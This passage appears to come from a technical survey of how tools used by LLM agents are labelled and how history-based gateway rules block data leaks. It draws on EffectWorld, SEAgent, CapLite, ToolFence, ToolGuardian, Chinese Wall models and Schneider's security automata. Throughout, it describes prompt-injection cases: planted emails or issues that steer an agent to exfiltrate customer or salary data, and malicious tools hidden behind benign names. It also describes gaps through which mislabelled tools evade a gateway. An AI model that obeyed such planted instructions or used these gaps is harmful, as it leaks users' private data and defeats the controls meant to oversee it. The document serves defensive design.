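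The category that Kovalenko and Redchych call DESTRUCTIVE does cover sending. They built EffectWorld, a simulated office for training small language models to use tools with care, and gave each tool one of four effects:

- **PURE** tools compute a result from their arguments alone, such as turning "next Friday" into a date.
- **READ** tools look at stored state and change nothing.
- **WRITE** tools make changes that someone can correct later, such as moving a meeting.
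- **DESTRUCTIVE** tools do something that nobody can take back, which includes deleting data, reaching other people and moving money.

Kovalenko and Redchych classify calls by their consequences, not by what happens inside the software. Sending an email is therefore DESTRUCTIVE, even though it only adds a message to the mailbox, because the recipients have read it. Each effect has a rule for the agent. For instance, an agent should read the current state before a WRITE, and should propose a DESTRUCTIVE call and wait for the user's agreement.

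The PURE category is worth adopting. A PURE tool, such as a calculator, returns only what already follows from its arguments, so it should have none of the three labels. Under a loose reading of retrieval, a calculator would count because it adds new information to the context, and a rule against sending after retrieval would then block an email because the agent had added up an invoice.

DESTRUCTIVE is less suitable for a sequence rule because it covers both `send_email` and `delete_event`, so a gateway meant to stop leaks can't use the label to identify which calls could send data out. This grouping causes no problem in EffectWorld, where the agent should ask before making either call, regardless of what came earlier.

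### Reversibility and disclosure

Waghmare and Sufi's five-level scale separates kinds of damage much more finely. It rates each call by what would be needed to recover from it.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the call changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back a recorded earlier state that the agent may write and that no outsider has seen changed | Act, then notify |
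| R2, compensable | A known further action that gives an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or work within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | A human, an outside process or open-ended effort; includes changes to access rights and passwords | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Recovery is impossible, as after a disclosure or the destruction of the only copy | Never act without approval |

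The difference between R1 and R2 can be small. Waghmare and Sufi found that creating and then removing one kind of table in SQLite, a widely used database program, left an empty internal table behind. The database was not exactly as before, though most users would accept the result.

MCP hints can't represent this difference. Waghmare and Sufi convert hints from trusted servers by labelling read-only tools R0. Of the remaining tools, they label open-world tools R4, closed-world destructive tools R3, and closed-world tools that only add things R1. No combination of hints gives R2, because the hints don't indicate whether a later action could make up for a tool's change.

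R4 still covers two different harms. Deleting the only copy of a private file is irreversible but reveals nothing to outsiders. If someone sends the customer list through a chat program, the recipient can read it before the message is deleted. Waghmare and Sufi therefore rate a disclosure as R4 even when the sender can delete the message. A company using their software can lower the rating of some other calls by documenting why they are recoverable, for example because it saves a copy first, but it can't lower the rating of a disclosure.

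Reversibility and disclosure are therefore separate but related properties. On this scale, every disclosure is irreversible, but many irreversible actions disclose nothing.

The two harms also need different rules. Deleting a file does the same harm whatever the agent read beforehand, so a gateway should check a deletion even if it is the first call of the session. The harm from an email depends largely on what the agent has read. If a company's sequence rule were "no R4 call after a read", the agent could not open an old draft, see that it was obsolete and permanently delete it, even though the deletion would reveal no secret. Waghmare and Sufi's records have an optional field that marks disclosures, and a leak rule would work better if it used that field instead of the class.

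The scale is coarsest at its lowest level, R0, which includes the data reads that begin a leak. A tool that reads payroll is in the same class as one that checks the time. In Waghmare and Sufi's draft registry, 333 of 536 tools have R0 as their base class.

### Describing a tool with several attributes

Ji, Wu and colleagues go furthest towards describing everything at once. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they present SEAgent, software that monitors an agent's tool calls and blocks dangerous paths between them. It gives each tool five attributes:

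- **Object:** what the tool acts on (LOCAL, EXTERNAL or PHYSICAL, such as a door lock)
- **Action:** READ, WRITE or EXECUTE
- **Sensitivity:** how serious the operation's impact is (LOW, MODERATE or HIGH)
- **Integrity:** whether the returned content is TRUSTED or UNFILTERED
- **Privacy:** whether the returned content is GENERAL or PERSONAL

The last two describe the data a tool returns, so SEAgent can distinguish a customer record from a news article, and a colleague's notes from a stranger's web page. SEAgent held the attack success rate to 0% on the attack benchmarks Ji and colleagues used.

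Two of their rules show what the attributes can express. One blocks a write or execute operation of moderate or high sensitivity if unfiltered content from an external tool came earlier on the path. If the company rates a change to the customer record as at least moderately sensitive, this rule would block a false note in workflow C, which a rule about external effects would allow. But workflow C is usually legitimate, and the manager would have to do without it or approve an exception.

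The other rule blocks `send_email` if an earlier tool on the path had the attributes PERSONAL and HIGH. This stops the theft in workflow B. If the company gives `search_crm` those attributes, the rule also stops the quote in workflow A, so the two extra attributes describing the returned data don't help in that case.

The rule also refers to `send_email` by name, so someone would have to extend it to cover `share_file`. A more general version could cover every tool labelled both EXTERNAL and WRITE, but it would still miss `get_webpage`, which counts as a READ. So even with five attributes, a tool that sends data while reading needs special treatment.

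In January 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) held a workshop of about 140 experts, which produced other ways to divide tools. NIST's *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* lists seven approaches, three of which are relevant here: sorting tools by function, by access pattern and by risk.

NIST's functional scheme groups tools by what they let the model do, under the headings perception, reasoning and action. It is good for listing an agent's capabilities, but it classes both an internal database and an internet search as "sensors" under perception, so a private source and a public one fall into the same category.

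The access scheme combines permissions (read only, constrained write, or write) with the environment (trusted or untrusted). It therefore records exposure to strangers' content, which GitLab's categories don't, but it has no category for reads that send data out. NIST's example of read-only access in an untrusted environment is deep research, in which an agent searches the open web for answers. Gurung and colleagues found that an agent of this kind leaked private facts through its search queries.

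Sorting tools by risk means considering how severe the possible harm is, whether its effects linger and whether someone can reverse them. NIST notes that these factors depend on where the tool is used. Participants didn't settle on one scheme, and some suggested combining several.

### The price of finer labels

The table sets the vocabularies side by side. Each column is something that a rule might need to know about a tool.

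| Vocabulary | Reads private data? | Brings in untrusted content? | Can send data out? | Destroys stored data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, mutation, external effect | No distinction from public data | No distinction from trusted content | Yes | Only as one kind of mutation |
| MCP hints | No | Only combined with sending | Only combined with receiving | Yes |
| SEP-1913 with the suggested hints | Yes | Yes | Yes, with `egressHint` | Yes, and whether it is reversible |
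| Trifecta flags | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| GitLab's categories | No | No | No | Yes |
| EffectWorld's effects | No | No | Only combined with deletion and payment | Only combined with sending and payment |
| R0 to R4 | No | No | Combined with destruction in R4, apart from an optional field | Yes, graded by recovery |
| SEAgent's attributes | Yes | Yes | For writes, but not for reads that send | Graded by seriousness, not by recovery |
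| NIST's access patterns | No | Yes | No | No |

More detailed labels take more work. Three yes-or-no labels allow eight combinations, which one person can learn in an afternoon and a second person can check. SEAgent's five attributes allow 108 (3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2). A company with 500 tools would have to make 2,500 judgements instead of 1,500, and recheck them whenever a tool changes.

Impact is also harder to judge. An auditor can check whether `update_crm` changes a record, but careful people can reasonably disagree about whether changing a customer's phone number has a low or a moderate impact. Extra labels give an auditor more to disagree with, and a wrong label may be harder to spot among many.

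Labels that are too coarse inconvenience users by blocking harmless actions. With a single retrieval label, an agent that has checked opening hours is blocked from sending an email, just as it would be after reading payroll data. Ji and colleagues chose attributes for their rules as a compromise, because fine-grained rules may need updating for each new tool and coarse ones raise many false alarms.

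The easiest way to improve leak prevention is probably to keep the three labels and, for retrieval tools only, also record whether the tool returns private data and whether strangers can write what it returns. The first is true of `search_crm`, the second of `get_webpage`, and both of `read_email`. A rule against external effects after private retrieval would then let the agent browse several public pages in a row, which the plain rule forbids. The agent could also email the opening hours. Once it had opened a customer's record, the gateway would block it from fetching web pages as well as sending emails.

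Workflow A is still blocked, because no label on `search_crm` or `send_email` can indicate that the quote is going to the customer it concerns.

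## How tools get their labels and when to trust them

A rule against sending data after reading it depends on correct labels. If someone has labelled `get_webpage` as retrieval alone, the gateway will let an agent use it to send a customer's record to an outside party, and nothing in the log will look wrong. A label can come from the tool's author, an administrator, a rule based on tool names, a language model, an analysis of the code, or a test run of the tool. These sources differ in how much work they take and the kinds of errors they produce.

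### What the author declares

An MCP server's author knows what its tools do, so the author's hints are the easiest labels to get, but authors can be careless or dishonest. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, raised this problem when developers reviewed the first proposal for hints. He thought the information would be very useful if clients could trust it, but wondered what a client could do with a flag that can't be trusted. Basil Hosmer replied that clients should ignore every hint from an untrusted server, even the tool's display title.

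As a compromise, the Model Context Protocol specification defines all of these fields as hints. Clients should distrust the hints unless they trust the server, and each client can decide how much weight to give them. A company can therefore base rules on hints from its own servers and treat hints from unfamiliar servers as background information. In practice, most clients trust any server that a user has installed.

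The defaults strengthen Hosmer's position. They are already the riskiest values, so an author who fills in a hint either repeats the default or makes the tool look safer, and a dishonest author would do the second. A stranger's hints therefore give a client that follows the defaults nothing it can safely use. The hints help only when someone else has already given the tool a less risky label. For example, if an administrator has marked a tool as internal but its author declares that it reaches the open world, the author is probably right, since authors have little reason to exaggerate the risk.

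The project also distinguishes hints from contracts. A hint is useful even if some servers get it wrong. A label that is useful only when it is true should be a contract, which the project would put in software that enforces it, such as access controls or the environment the tool runs in. A rule against leaks therefore needs contracts. For example, a company could run the server behind `search_crm` on a network that connects only to the customer database. Whatever its author declared, the tool then has no external effect because the server can't connect to anything else.

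Many tool developers don't add hints to their tools. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found hints on only 325 of 1,856 tools. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official MCP registry and looked for destructive tools, which they define to include tools that send messages. They estimated that 70% of these tools had neither a destructive hint nor a confirmation step, though the margin of error was wide (43% to 88%).

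Tool authors also have little incentive to improve their labels. Yao and colleagues traced tool calls through 41 open-source applications and developer kits, and in 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive did not change how the call was handled.

### An administrator's list

A company's administrator has no reason to lie about a tool and knows things its author can't, such as whether customers can see the field that `update_crm` changes. The main drawback is the time administrators need, for which *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) provides a rough guide. A language model sorted 12,230 MCP tools by capability, for instance marking a `read_file` tool as one that accesses private data. Checking its answers by hand took 71 hours, or 21 seconds per tool. At that speed, an administrator could check 500 tools in about three hours.

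A person can compare a tool's description with its proposed label in 21 seconds. That is enough time to catch obvious mistakes, but not to find a rarely used option that writes to a file or contacts another server.

### Rules that look at names

A program can label tools with very little work by checking the verbs in their names and descriptions. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) uses this method in a defence for agents that run on small language models. It takes the first verb from a tool's name and the first from its docstring, the short description that programmers attach to a function. It then compares them with a list of 14 read verbs, such as "get" and "search", and a list of 31 effect verbs, such as "send" and "delete".

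- If both verbs are read verbs, the tool is read-only.
- If either is an effect verb, the tool is a write tool.
- In every other case the tool is unclassified, and CapLite refuses to run it.

CapLite then checks the tool's arguments. In a write tool, it treats arguments such as recipients, amounts and file identifiers as sensitive, and allows only values that appear in the user's request or that the user confirms. It treats a web address as sensitive even in a read-only tool.

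Xu and colleagues tested this last precaution by planting instructions to fetch the attacker's address with a read-only tool. The attack succeeded in 85 of 168 attempts against undefended agents and in none against CapLite. Labelling tools by their verbs alone would have let those requests through, since "get" is a read verb.

The verbs sort the account manager's six tools sensibly, but "write" covers both `update_crm` and `send_email`. A rule against leaks would require splitting the effect verbs further, separating "send", "share" and "publish" from "rename" and "set". "Update" would remain ambiguous because it doesn't show whether customers can see the record.

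CapLite's read and write labels for AgentDojo's 74 tools all matched those from a language model. However, benchmark tools tend to have tidy names. Yao and colleagues used a program with similar rules to find possibly destructive tools in real repositories. When they listed every tool in 40 of those repositories, the program had left 83% of the destructive ones unflagged. It had also failed to find some of the tools in the code.

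CapLite would refuse a tool called `export_report`, because "export" is on neither list, and the user would lose a feature. A program that only looks for dangerous words would treat this unfamiliar verb as harmless.

Names also come from the tool's author, and an author who wants to steal files can call the tool `get_weather`. Xu and colleagues assume that the tools and their documentation are honest. Without that assumption, the method is no safer than hints.

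### Labels from a language model

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) uses a language model to label tools. The model reads each tool's description and its schema, the formal list of arguments, and returns the operation, an effect such as READ, COMMUNICATION, FINANCIAL or DELETE, and the sensitive arguments. CapLite infers risk from parts of a tool's or parameter's name. ToolFence's prompt forbids this and requires the model to consider the description and schema as a whole.

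A model that reads tool descriptions can follow instructions hidden in them, so ToolFence keeps two lists of tools. The agent sees a catalogue that may contain text from outside suppliers, while the labelling model sees only descriptions that the operator controls. The operator fixes the resulting labels in a manifest before the agent starts work. A separate model call later plans which actions the user's request requires, but ordinary software takes the effect labels from the manifest and overwrites any that the planner suggests. A malicious description can still influence which tool the agent picks, but it can't change a label.

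Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on MCPTox, a benchmark that hides instructions in tool descriptions. With the model Qwen3-max, attacks succeeded 38.1% of the time against an undefended agent and 6.1% with ToolFence. ToolFence also checks arguments and limits how often the agent may repeat an action, so this result doesn't show how many labels were correct.

Yao and colleagues tested accuracy more directly. They had GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon independently label 366 tools, with access to the code. The two models agreed on whether a tool was destructive in 89% of cases, and Claude Opus 5.5 decided the rest. Two people then labelled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They were sure about 56 and agreed with the models on 51 of those. In the other five cases, the models had labelled an action destructive, but the people judged it reversible or harmless.

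That is the better kind of mistake to make. Strong models are probably good labellers, but a sample of 60 can easily miss a rare, serious error, and smaller models may do worse. Xu and colleagues tested Progent, a defence in which the agent's own model writes the rules for each request and revises them as it works. Attacks succeeded with 14 of 15 open models, none larger than 35 billion parameters. Labelling is easier than writing those rules because it happens once per tool, before the agent has read any untrusted text. A company can afford to use the best model available and have a person check the result.

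### Analysis of the code

A tool's description can leave out something that its code does. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that analyses tools written in Rust. It traces data through the code without running it and notes where the data reach a function that affects the outside world, such as one that writes a file or uses the network. It then produces a short summary of the tool's effects, called a synopsis.

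Their example is a `write_file` tool, described as writing content to a file. The researchers added undisclosed code that also reports the size of the content to a metrics service. The synopsis shows that the content affects both a file write and a network write. The description suggests only a mutation, but the network write means the tool needs the external-effect label too.

Because the analysis considers every possible run, it often finds more effects than a particular call will have. For example, it can't determine whether `write_file` will write to the project folder or to a system file, because the path is supplied only when the tool is called. Adam and colleagues replayed three scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. Decisions based on the synopsis alone blocked all three harmful versions but also blocked one of the harmless ones. When developers wrapped the risky functions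 in small sandboxes that check the actual path or destination, the prototype decided all six cases correctly. Six cases are enough to demonstrate the idea but too few to estimate an error rate.

This method requires a lot of work from toolmakers, who have to run the analysis, add the sandboxes and prove that the program on their server is the one they analysed. This proof, called remote attestation, needs special hardware support. Many tools are written in Python or JavaScript, which are much harder to analyse reliably, and the analysis would reject more valid calls.

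The analysis also stops where the program calls a shell command, a database or a web service. If `update_crm` calls an outside firm's web service, the analysis finds a network write but can't show whether that service then emails the customer.

### ToolGuardian's vetting experiment

Another option is to run the tool and watch what it does. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) measured what this adds to the other kinds of evidence. The study used 16 MCP tools, eight benign and eight malicious versions of real open-source tools. The malicious versions kept their original descriptions and still did their advertised job, but also did things like sending database records to a remote server.

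ToolGuardian used four levels of evidence to decide whether to admit each tool. The first was the tool's description. The second added its system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or a connection. The third added a trial run with sample inputs and simulated outside services, and the fourth added analysis of the source code. At each level, a fixed set of logical rules could reject the tool, admit it with restrictions or a warning, or admit it freely.

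| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected (of 8) | Benign tools rejected (of 8) | Benign tools restricted (of 8) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.56 |
| Plus system calls | 5 | 0 | 8 | 0.77 |
| Plus trial run | 6 | 0 | 8 | 0.86 |
| Plus source code | 7 | 2 | 6 | 0.82 |

The F1 score combines precision (*P*), the share of rejected tools that were malicious, with recall (*R*), the share of malicious tools that ToolGuardian rejected. It equals 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). With descriptions alone, *P* was 5/10 and *R* was 5/8, so F1 was 0.56.

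Checking system calls improved the score by clearing the five benign tools that the rules had wrongly rejected. Checking source code caught one more malicious tool but made the rules reject two benign ones. One of these two was an ordinary terminal controller, whose code could start other programs, execute code and capture the screen. Code analysis shows everything a program could do, which makes powerful tools look alarming, even though legitimate administration tools need many of the same capabilities that malicious tools would have.

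The outcome also depends on how strictly the reviewer interprets the evidence. Given the same facts at the fourth level, a simple program that added up risk scores rejected all eight malicious tools and five of the benign ones. The test covered only 16 tools, and the drop from 0.86 to 0.82 comes from three decisions, which is too few to conclude that source code generally makes vetting worse.

Labelling a tool is also easier than vetting it. Ravindran and Deochake had to decide whether a tool was malicious, which they couldn't determine from its capabilities alone. A label records only what the tool can do. The terminal controller should have all three labels whether or not its author is honest, so the evidence that got it wrongly rejected would have been enough to label it correctly.

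Each kind of evidence is incomplete. A system call can reveal a network connection without showing whether it is a normal request or data theft. A trial run can miss behaviour that only certain inputs trigger.

### How often labels disagree

Waghmare and Sufi converted tools' MCP hints into their own classes, which run from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible), and compared them with the labels in their own registry. The two labels differed for 118 of 481 tools. The hint-based label was higher for 85 of these and lower for 33. Sufi then reviewed 150 tools with an AI assistant and rated 148 of them. His rating matched the registry for 75, was higher for 67 and was lower for 6.

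The figures of 25% and 49% are rates of disagreement and can't be read as error rates, because the study had no set of correct answers. The registry is itself a draft that AI helped to write. Sufi was not an independent judge, since he is a co-author and approved 139 of his ratings in batches from the assistant's suggestions. Even if he had matched the registry every time, both could have been wrong. Thirteen of the differences with the hints were unavoidable, because no combination of hints converts to R2.

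The 150 tools weren't a typical sample either, since they included every R1 and R2 tool in the registry. Sufi agreed with the registry on 28 of 34 R0 tools and 30 of 34 R4 tools, but on only 1 of 31 R1 tools. Most disagreements were about how hard a change is to undo, which matters little for preventing leaks.

A smaller group of ten tools is more worrying. Their developers declared them read-only, but the registry rated them R4, which covers disclosure as well as irreversible destruction. If the registry is right, a gateway that relied on the hints would treat ten of the most dangerous tools as harmless.

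### Unknown tools and tools that change

A gateway will eventually have to handle a tool that nobody has labelled. MCP's defaults, Waghmare and Sufi's software and CapLite all treat such a tool as the most dangerous kind. A gateway that uses the three labels would do the same by giving the tool all of them. But if the gateway also counts a call's own labels when deciding whether to block that call, as it must to stop `share_file`, the unlabelled tool can never run.

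This default is safe, but it interrupts users too often to be bearable unless someone soon labels the harmless tools. Yao and colleagues calculated what would happen if every application asked the user before running any tool not marked read-only or non-destructive. When they paired destructive tools with 25 applications, the share of pairs in which the tool would run without anyone's approval fell from 60.7% to 5.4%. But for tools that their program had flagged and that turned out not to be destructive, the share of pairs in which the user would have to answer a prompt rose from 32.5% to 82.6%.

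The remaining 5.4% came from destructive tools whose authors had apparently marked them as safe. A default can't help with these tools, because it applies only where the author left the hint blank.

A correct label can also become wrong when the tool changes. In the July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a server's list of tools comes with a time limit, and a client may reuse its saved copy until the limit expires. The client receives notices of changes only if it has asked for them. A gateway could therefore keep applying an old label to a tool that has gained an argument for sending its results elsewhere.

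One remedy is to store a fingerprint of each tool's name, description and schema alongside its label, and to treat the tool as unknown if the fingerprint changes. This doesn't catch new code behind an unchanged description, which is how ToolGuardian's malicious tools worked. To detect such a change in a tool on somebody else's server, a company would need remote attestation. Alternatively, it can run its own copy of the tool and control both the updates and the network.

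### The unequal cost of mistakes

A wrong label can either open a hole or block legitimate work.

| Mistake | Result | Who notices |
|---|---|---|
| `get_webpage` lacks the external-effect label | It can send out a customer's record after `search_crm` | Probably nobody |
| `search_crm` lacks the retrieval label | The gateway records no read, so `send_email` can send the customer list | Probably nobody |
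| `update_crm` wrongly has the external-effect label | The gateway refuses the note in workflow C, after the agent has read the customer's website | The manager, at once |
| A calculator wrongly has the retrieval label | The gateway refuses an email after a sum | The manager, at once |

Labels that are too strict tend to get fixed, because they block work and someone complains. A missing label causes no error message and can go unnoticed for years. Since administrators almost never hear about labels that are too lax, complaints push labels toward being less strict.

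Suppose an administrator thinks there is a probability *p* that a tool can send data out. Let *L* be the expected harm if it can but lacks the external-effect label, and *B* the harm from blocked work if it can't but has the label. The expected harm is *pL* without the label and (1 − *p*)*B* with it, so adding the label does less expected harm whenever *p* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *L*). If *L* is a thousand times *B*, the threshold is about 0.1%, so even a slight suspicion justifies the label.

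Small error rates also add up across many tools. If a company has 100 tools that can send data out, and its labelling method has an independent 2% chance of missing each one, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. An attacker who can steer the agent needs only one missed tool to leak data.

When sources disagree, it is safest to let any of them add a label and to be strict about removing one. A stranger's hint, a suspicious verb or a network write in the code is enough to add the external-effect label. To remove it, a company should have evidence that the tool's author couldn't fake, such as a network that blocks all of the tool's outgoing traffic. Every extra source will also add some wrong labels, which will cause some of the users' harmless calls to be refused.

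## The session rule and what it guarantees

A label describes a single tool, but most leaks take at least two calls, so the gateway has to keep a record of earlier calls and use it to decide whether to allow the next one. Computer scientists call this history-based access control. They had worked out much of the theory, including the approach's main weaknesses, by about 2000.

### Access rules that depend on the past

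One source was the financial industry's custom that an analyst must not use inside information about one client to advise a competitor. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash turned this custom into rules for a computer. Their model keeps each company's files together in a dataset and groups the datasets of competing companies. A new analyst can open any dataset. Once she has opened Oil Company A's, the computer blocks her from opening Oil Company B's but still lets her open Bank A's, because banks and oil companies don't compete. If she had opened Oil Company B's first, the computer would have blocked her from opening Oil Company A's.

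A fixed list of permissions can't express this rule, because whether an analyst may open a file depends on what they have already opened. Brewer and Nash's system therefore keeps a table with a row for each user and a column for each file, and marks every file a user has opened.

Brewer and Nash also found a way around the rule. Suppose one analyst works on Oil Company A and Bank A, and a colleague works on Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first analyst copies Oil Company A's figures into Bank A's files, the colleague can read them there, although neither has opened a forbidden dataset. Brewer and Nash prevented this with a second rule, which lets users write to a dataset only if they can't read confidential information in any other dataset. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, objected that this lets a user write to only one object, and only early in the system's life.

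In the 1990s, web browsers began to download and run small programs from strangers' sites. In *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code*, Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary (1998) wanted to let such programs do useful work without being able to steal files. An editor needs the user's files and a browser needs the network, but a program with access to both can send the files away. One of their example rules lets a program read local files only if it has never opened a network connection, and open a connection only if it has never read a local file. Their software can enforce this rule by storing just two yes-or-no values for each program.

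*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives a general theory of such rules. It describes a monitor as a security automaton, a simple machine that reads a program's steps one at a time and stops the program when it attempts a forbidden step. The paper's first example, "No Send after FileRead", is almost exactly the rule an agent's gateway needs. The automaton for this rule has two states. It starts in "no file read", where it accepts every step. A FileRead moves it permanently to "file read", where it accepts every step except Send.

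Schneider also proved that a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, because it sees one run of a program and has to decide from the steps so far. A safety property is a rule that is broken at a definite step, after which no later step can repair the violation. The rule "no send after a file read" is a safety property, but "no information from the file reaches the message" isn't, because whether a message reveals a file depends on what the message would have contained if the file had been different. The monitor would have to compare the current run with runs that never took place.

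A monitor that observes only the current run must therefore enforce a stricter rule to stop every leak, and that rule also blocks some harmless runs. Suppose the agent reads a customer's record and then emails the standard price list. The gateway blocks the email because it can't determine that the email would have been the same whatever the record contained. Better rules can make such mistakes rarer, but can't eliminate them without allowing some leaks.

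Schneider's monitor ends the whole program, while a gateway usually refuses one call and lets the agent continue. Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002) studied monitors that let the program continue in *More Enforceable Security Policies*. This is useful because an agent that can't send an email can still save a draft for the manager to send.

### The rule for an agent's session

For each session, the gateway keeps a set of the labels of the calls it has allowed so far. The set starts empty. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway looks up the call's labels and refuses the call if it has an external effect, the set already contains retrieval, and no exception applies. Otherwise, the gateway adds the call's labels to the set and runs the call.

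```
seen = {}                          # start of the session

for each call the agent proposes:
    new = labels(call)
    if external_effect in new
            and retrieval in seen
            and no exception applies:
        refuse the call
    else:
        seen = seen ∪ new
        run the call
```

The set can only grow until the session ends. A refused call adds nothing, because it never ran.

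The gateway adds the labels before the tool runs, so a search that fails halfway still counts as retrieval. This is the cautious choice, since some data may have arrived before the error. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, treats limits on use in the same way, so an agent allowed to send one message uses up its allowance even if the attempt fails. The drawback for the account manager is that the assistant can lose its right to send email because of a database outage, even though it received no data.

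| Workflow | Call | Labels in the set before the call | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (quote) | `search_crm` | None | Run |
| | `send_email` | Retrieval | Refuse |
| B (theft) | `read_email` | None | Run |
| | `search_crm` | Retrieval | Run |
| | `send_email` | Retrieval | Refuse |
| C (note) | `get_webpage` | None | Run |
| | `update_crm` | Retrieval, external effect | Run |

In workflow B, the agent reads the planted message and the whole customer list before the gateway intervenes. The attacker controls the agent but can't use it to email the list out. After workflow C, the set contains all three labels, so the agent can't send an email or open a second web page until a new session starts.

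The check uses the set as it was before the call, so it misses a `share_file` call that is the first call in a session. Counting a call's own labels would block every web page, so a simpler fix is to put `share_file` under an ordinary permission, such as one that always requires the manager's approval.

Waghmare and Sufi's software includes a working version of the rule. Once a session has read any data, the session guard assigns the highest class, R4, to every call that can send data out, unless all of the call's destinations are on an allow-list. By default, the software then asks the user whether to allow the call instead of refusing it, so how strictly the rule is enforced depends on the user's answers.

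### Stricter and looser versions

If only private retrieval counts, the agent can keep browsing public pages, and the decisions on all three workflows stay the same. The mark for private data has to cover more than original records. Ji and colleagues instruct their model to also label as personal anything generated from personal information, and sensitive details that people have published by accident. Without the rule on generated data, a tool that summarises customer records could return their contents unmarked.

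A looser version refuses an external effect only if the session has contained both private data and untrusted content. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) similarly recommends that, until researchers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent have at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing state or communicating externally. An agent that needs all three requires supervision, such as a human who approves its actions. A gateway announced on a programmers' forum (76SlashDolphin, *Show HN*, 2025) blocks whichever call would complete the narrower trifecta.

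The Rule of Two also covers the false note in workflow C, because Meta's third property includes changes of state. The agent reads a stranger's website and then changes the customer database, which is both a sensitive system and stored state, so a human has to approve the change. If the third property covered only external communication, the agent could write the note without approval.

Like the trifecta flags, both versions allow the quote in workflow A if only staff write the customer records. But many quotes begin with an email from the customer. Once the agent has opened that email, the gateway has to block the quote as well as the theft in workflow B.

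Edjlali and colleagues' rule is stricter than the plain one because it forbids reading and connecting in either order. They needed this because a network connection stays open, so a program could connect first, read a file later, and send it without asking for a new connection. An email can't carry anything the agent reads after sending it, so the stricter rule would block harmless work, such as looking up the next customer after confirming an appointment by email. However, some external effects do last. If the agent shares a folder with a customer, the customer can read whatever the agent adds later. The gateway then has to either treat every write to that folder as an external effect or forbid private retrieval for the rest of the session.

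Rules can also describe longer sequences. One of Muruaga's policies lets an agent read a document and send a message to a colleague, because office work requires it, but forbids reading, writing and then sending internally. The gateway has to store the order of the calls and check whether the forbidden steps occur in that order, even if other calls come between them.

With the three labels used here, blocking the sequence retrieval, mutation, external effect adds nothing to the plain rule, because any session that contains it also contains retrieval followed by external effect. A company that blocked only the longer sequence would allow the theft in workflow B, which involves no mutation. Blocking longer sequences helps only where a company has deliberately permitted the shorter one.

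A rule can also require the middle step. For example, Agenra's history rules can check for a review between a read and a later send. But Shivakumar and colleagues warn that a review at the right point in the sequence doesn't show that the reviewer looked at everything that went into the message.

| Version | Workflow A (quote) | Workflow B (theft) | Workflow C (note) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rule | Refuses the email | Refuses the email | Allows |
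| Only private retrieval counts | Refuses the email | Refuses the email | Allows |
| Private data and untrusted content must both come first | Allows, if only staff write the records | Refuses the email | Allows |
| Meta's Rule of Two | Allows, if only staff write the records | Requires supervision | Requires supervision |
| Retrieval and external effect exclude each other | Refuses the email | Refuses the email | Allows |
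| Only retrieval, mutation, external effect in that order | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Review required between retrieval and external effect | Allows after a review | Refuses without a review | Allows |

### Refusing the private read instead

All of these versions can let the agent read private data and then stop the agent from sending it. The gateway can also refuse the agent the private data, as SAMOS, the gateway in Ntousakis's thesis, does. In SAMOS, every tool has one confidentiality label for the data it reads and another for the places it writes to, and each label is either high or low. A session starts at low unless the user declares it high, and the tools the agent uses then set its level.

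In the GitHub attack, the agent first calls `list_issues` on a public repository, which gives the session a low level. When the planted issue then directs the agent to a private repository, SAMOS blocks the read, so the salary never enters the agent's context. The agent can still edit the public README. This resembles Brewer and Nash's first rule, which also blocks a read because of an earlier one.

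Refusing the read protects better against a missing label. Suppose a tool can send data out but nobody has marked it as having an external effect. Under the plain rule, an agent that has read a customer's record can send it through that tool. SAMOS prevents this leak if the agent has already been on a public page, because it doesn't let the agent read the record.

The session rule restricts work that combines public and private sources. An agent that has opened a competitor's website can't then open the company's own sales figures, even to write a comparison that stays inside the company. The plain rule would allow the comparison and block only sending it outside the company.

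Workflow B shows that data can be untrusted without being public. An inbox is confidential, so `read_email` has a high read label and the session becomes high. SAMOS would then allow `search_crm`, which is also high, even though the agent has just read a stranger's instructions. To stop the theft, the gateway would need a second policy that forbids a high session from writing to a low destination, such as an outside email address. SAMOS's labels can express this policy, but Ntousakis demonstrates only how the read is refused. The second policy would also block the quote in workflow A.

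To refuse a read, the gateway also needs a label showing whether the data is private before the tool runs. `get_file_contents` can open both public and private repositories. Ntousakis suggests either having the tool report the confidentiality of each file it returns or splitting it into `get_public_file` and `get_private_file`. With the first method, the label is available only after the tool has fetched the file, so the gateway has to withhold the file from the model until it has checked the label. With the second, each tool has a fixed label, but the agent has to choose the right tool.

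Doing public research before private work can reduce the conflict. Meta suggests that an agent could start with internet access and no private data, then make a one-way switch that gives it access to internal systems and removes its ability to communicate. The agent could still use its earlier research in a private document. Ntousakis proposes that if a private session needs public information, it could start a separate session with another agent. But the request to that agent could contain private data, so the gateway has to treat it as an outgoing message.

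### The Agentic Principal Chain

Muruaga states the rule mathematically in a model that he calls the Agentic Principal Chain. A principal is anyone who acts with authority in the session: the user, the main agent, or a sub-agent to which another agent has given part of the task. Each principal has a scope

S = (R, A, D, X)

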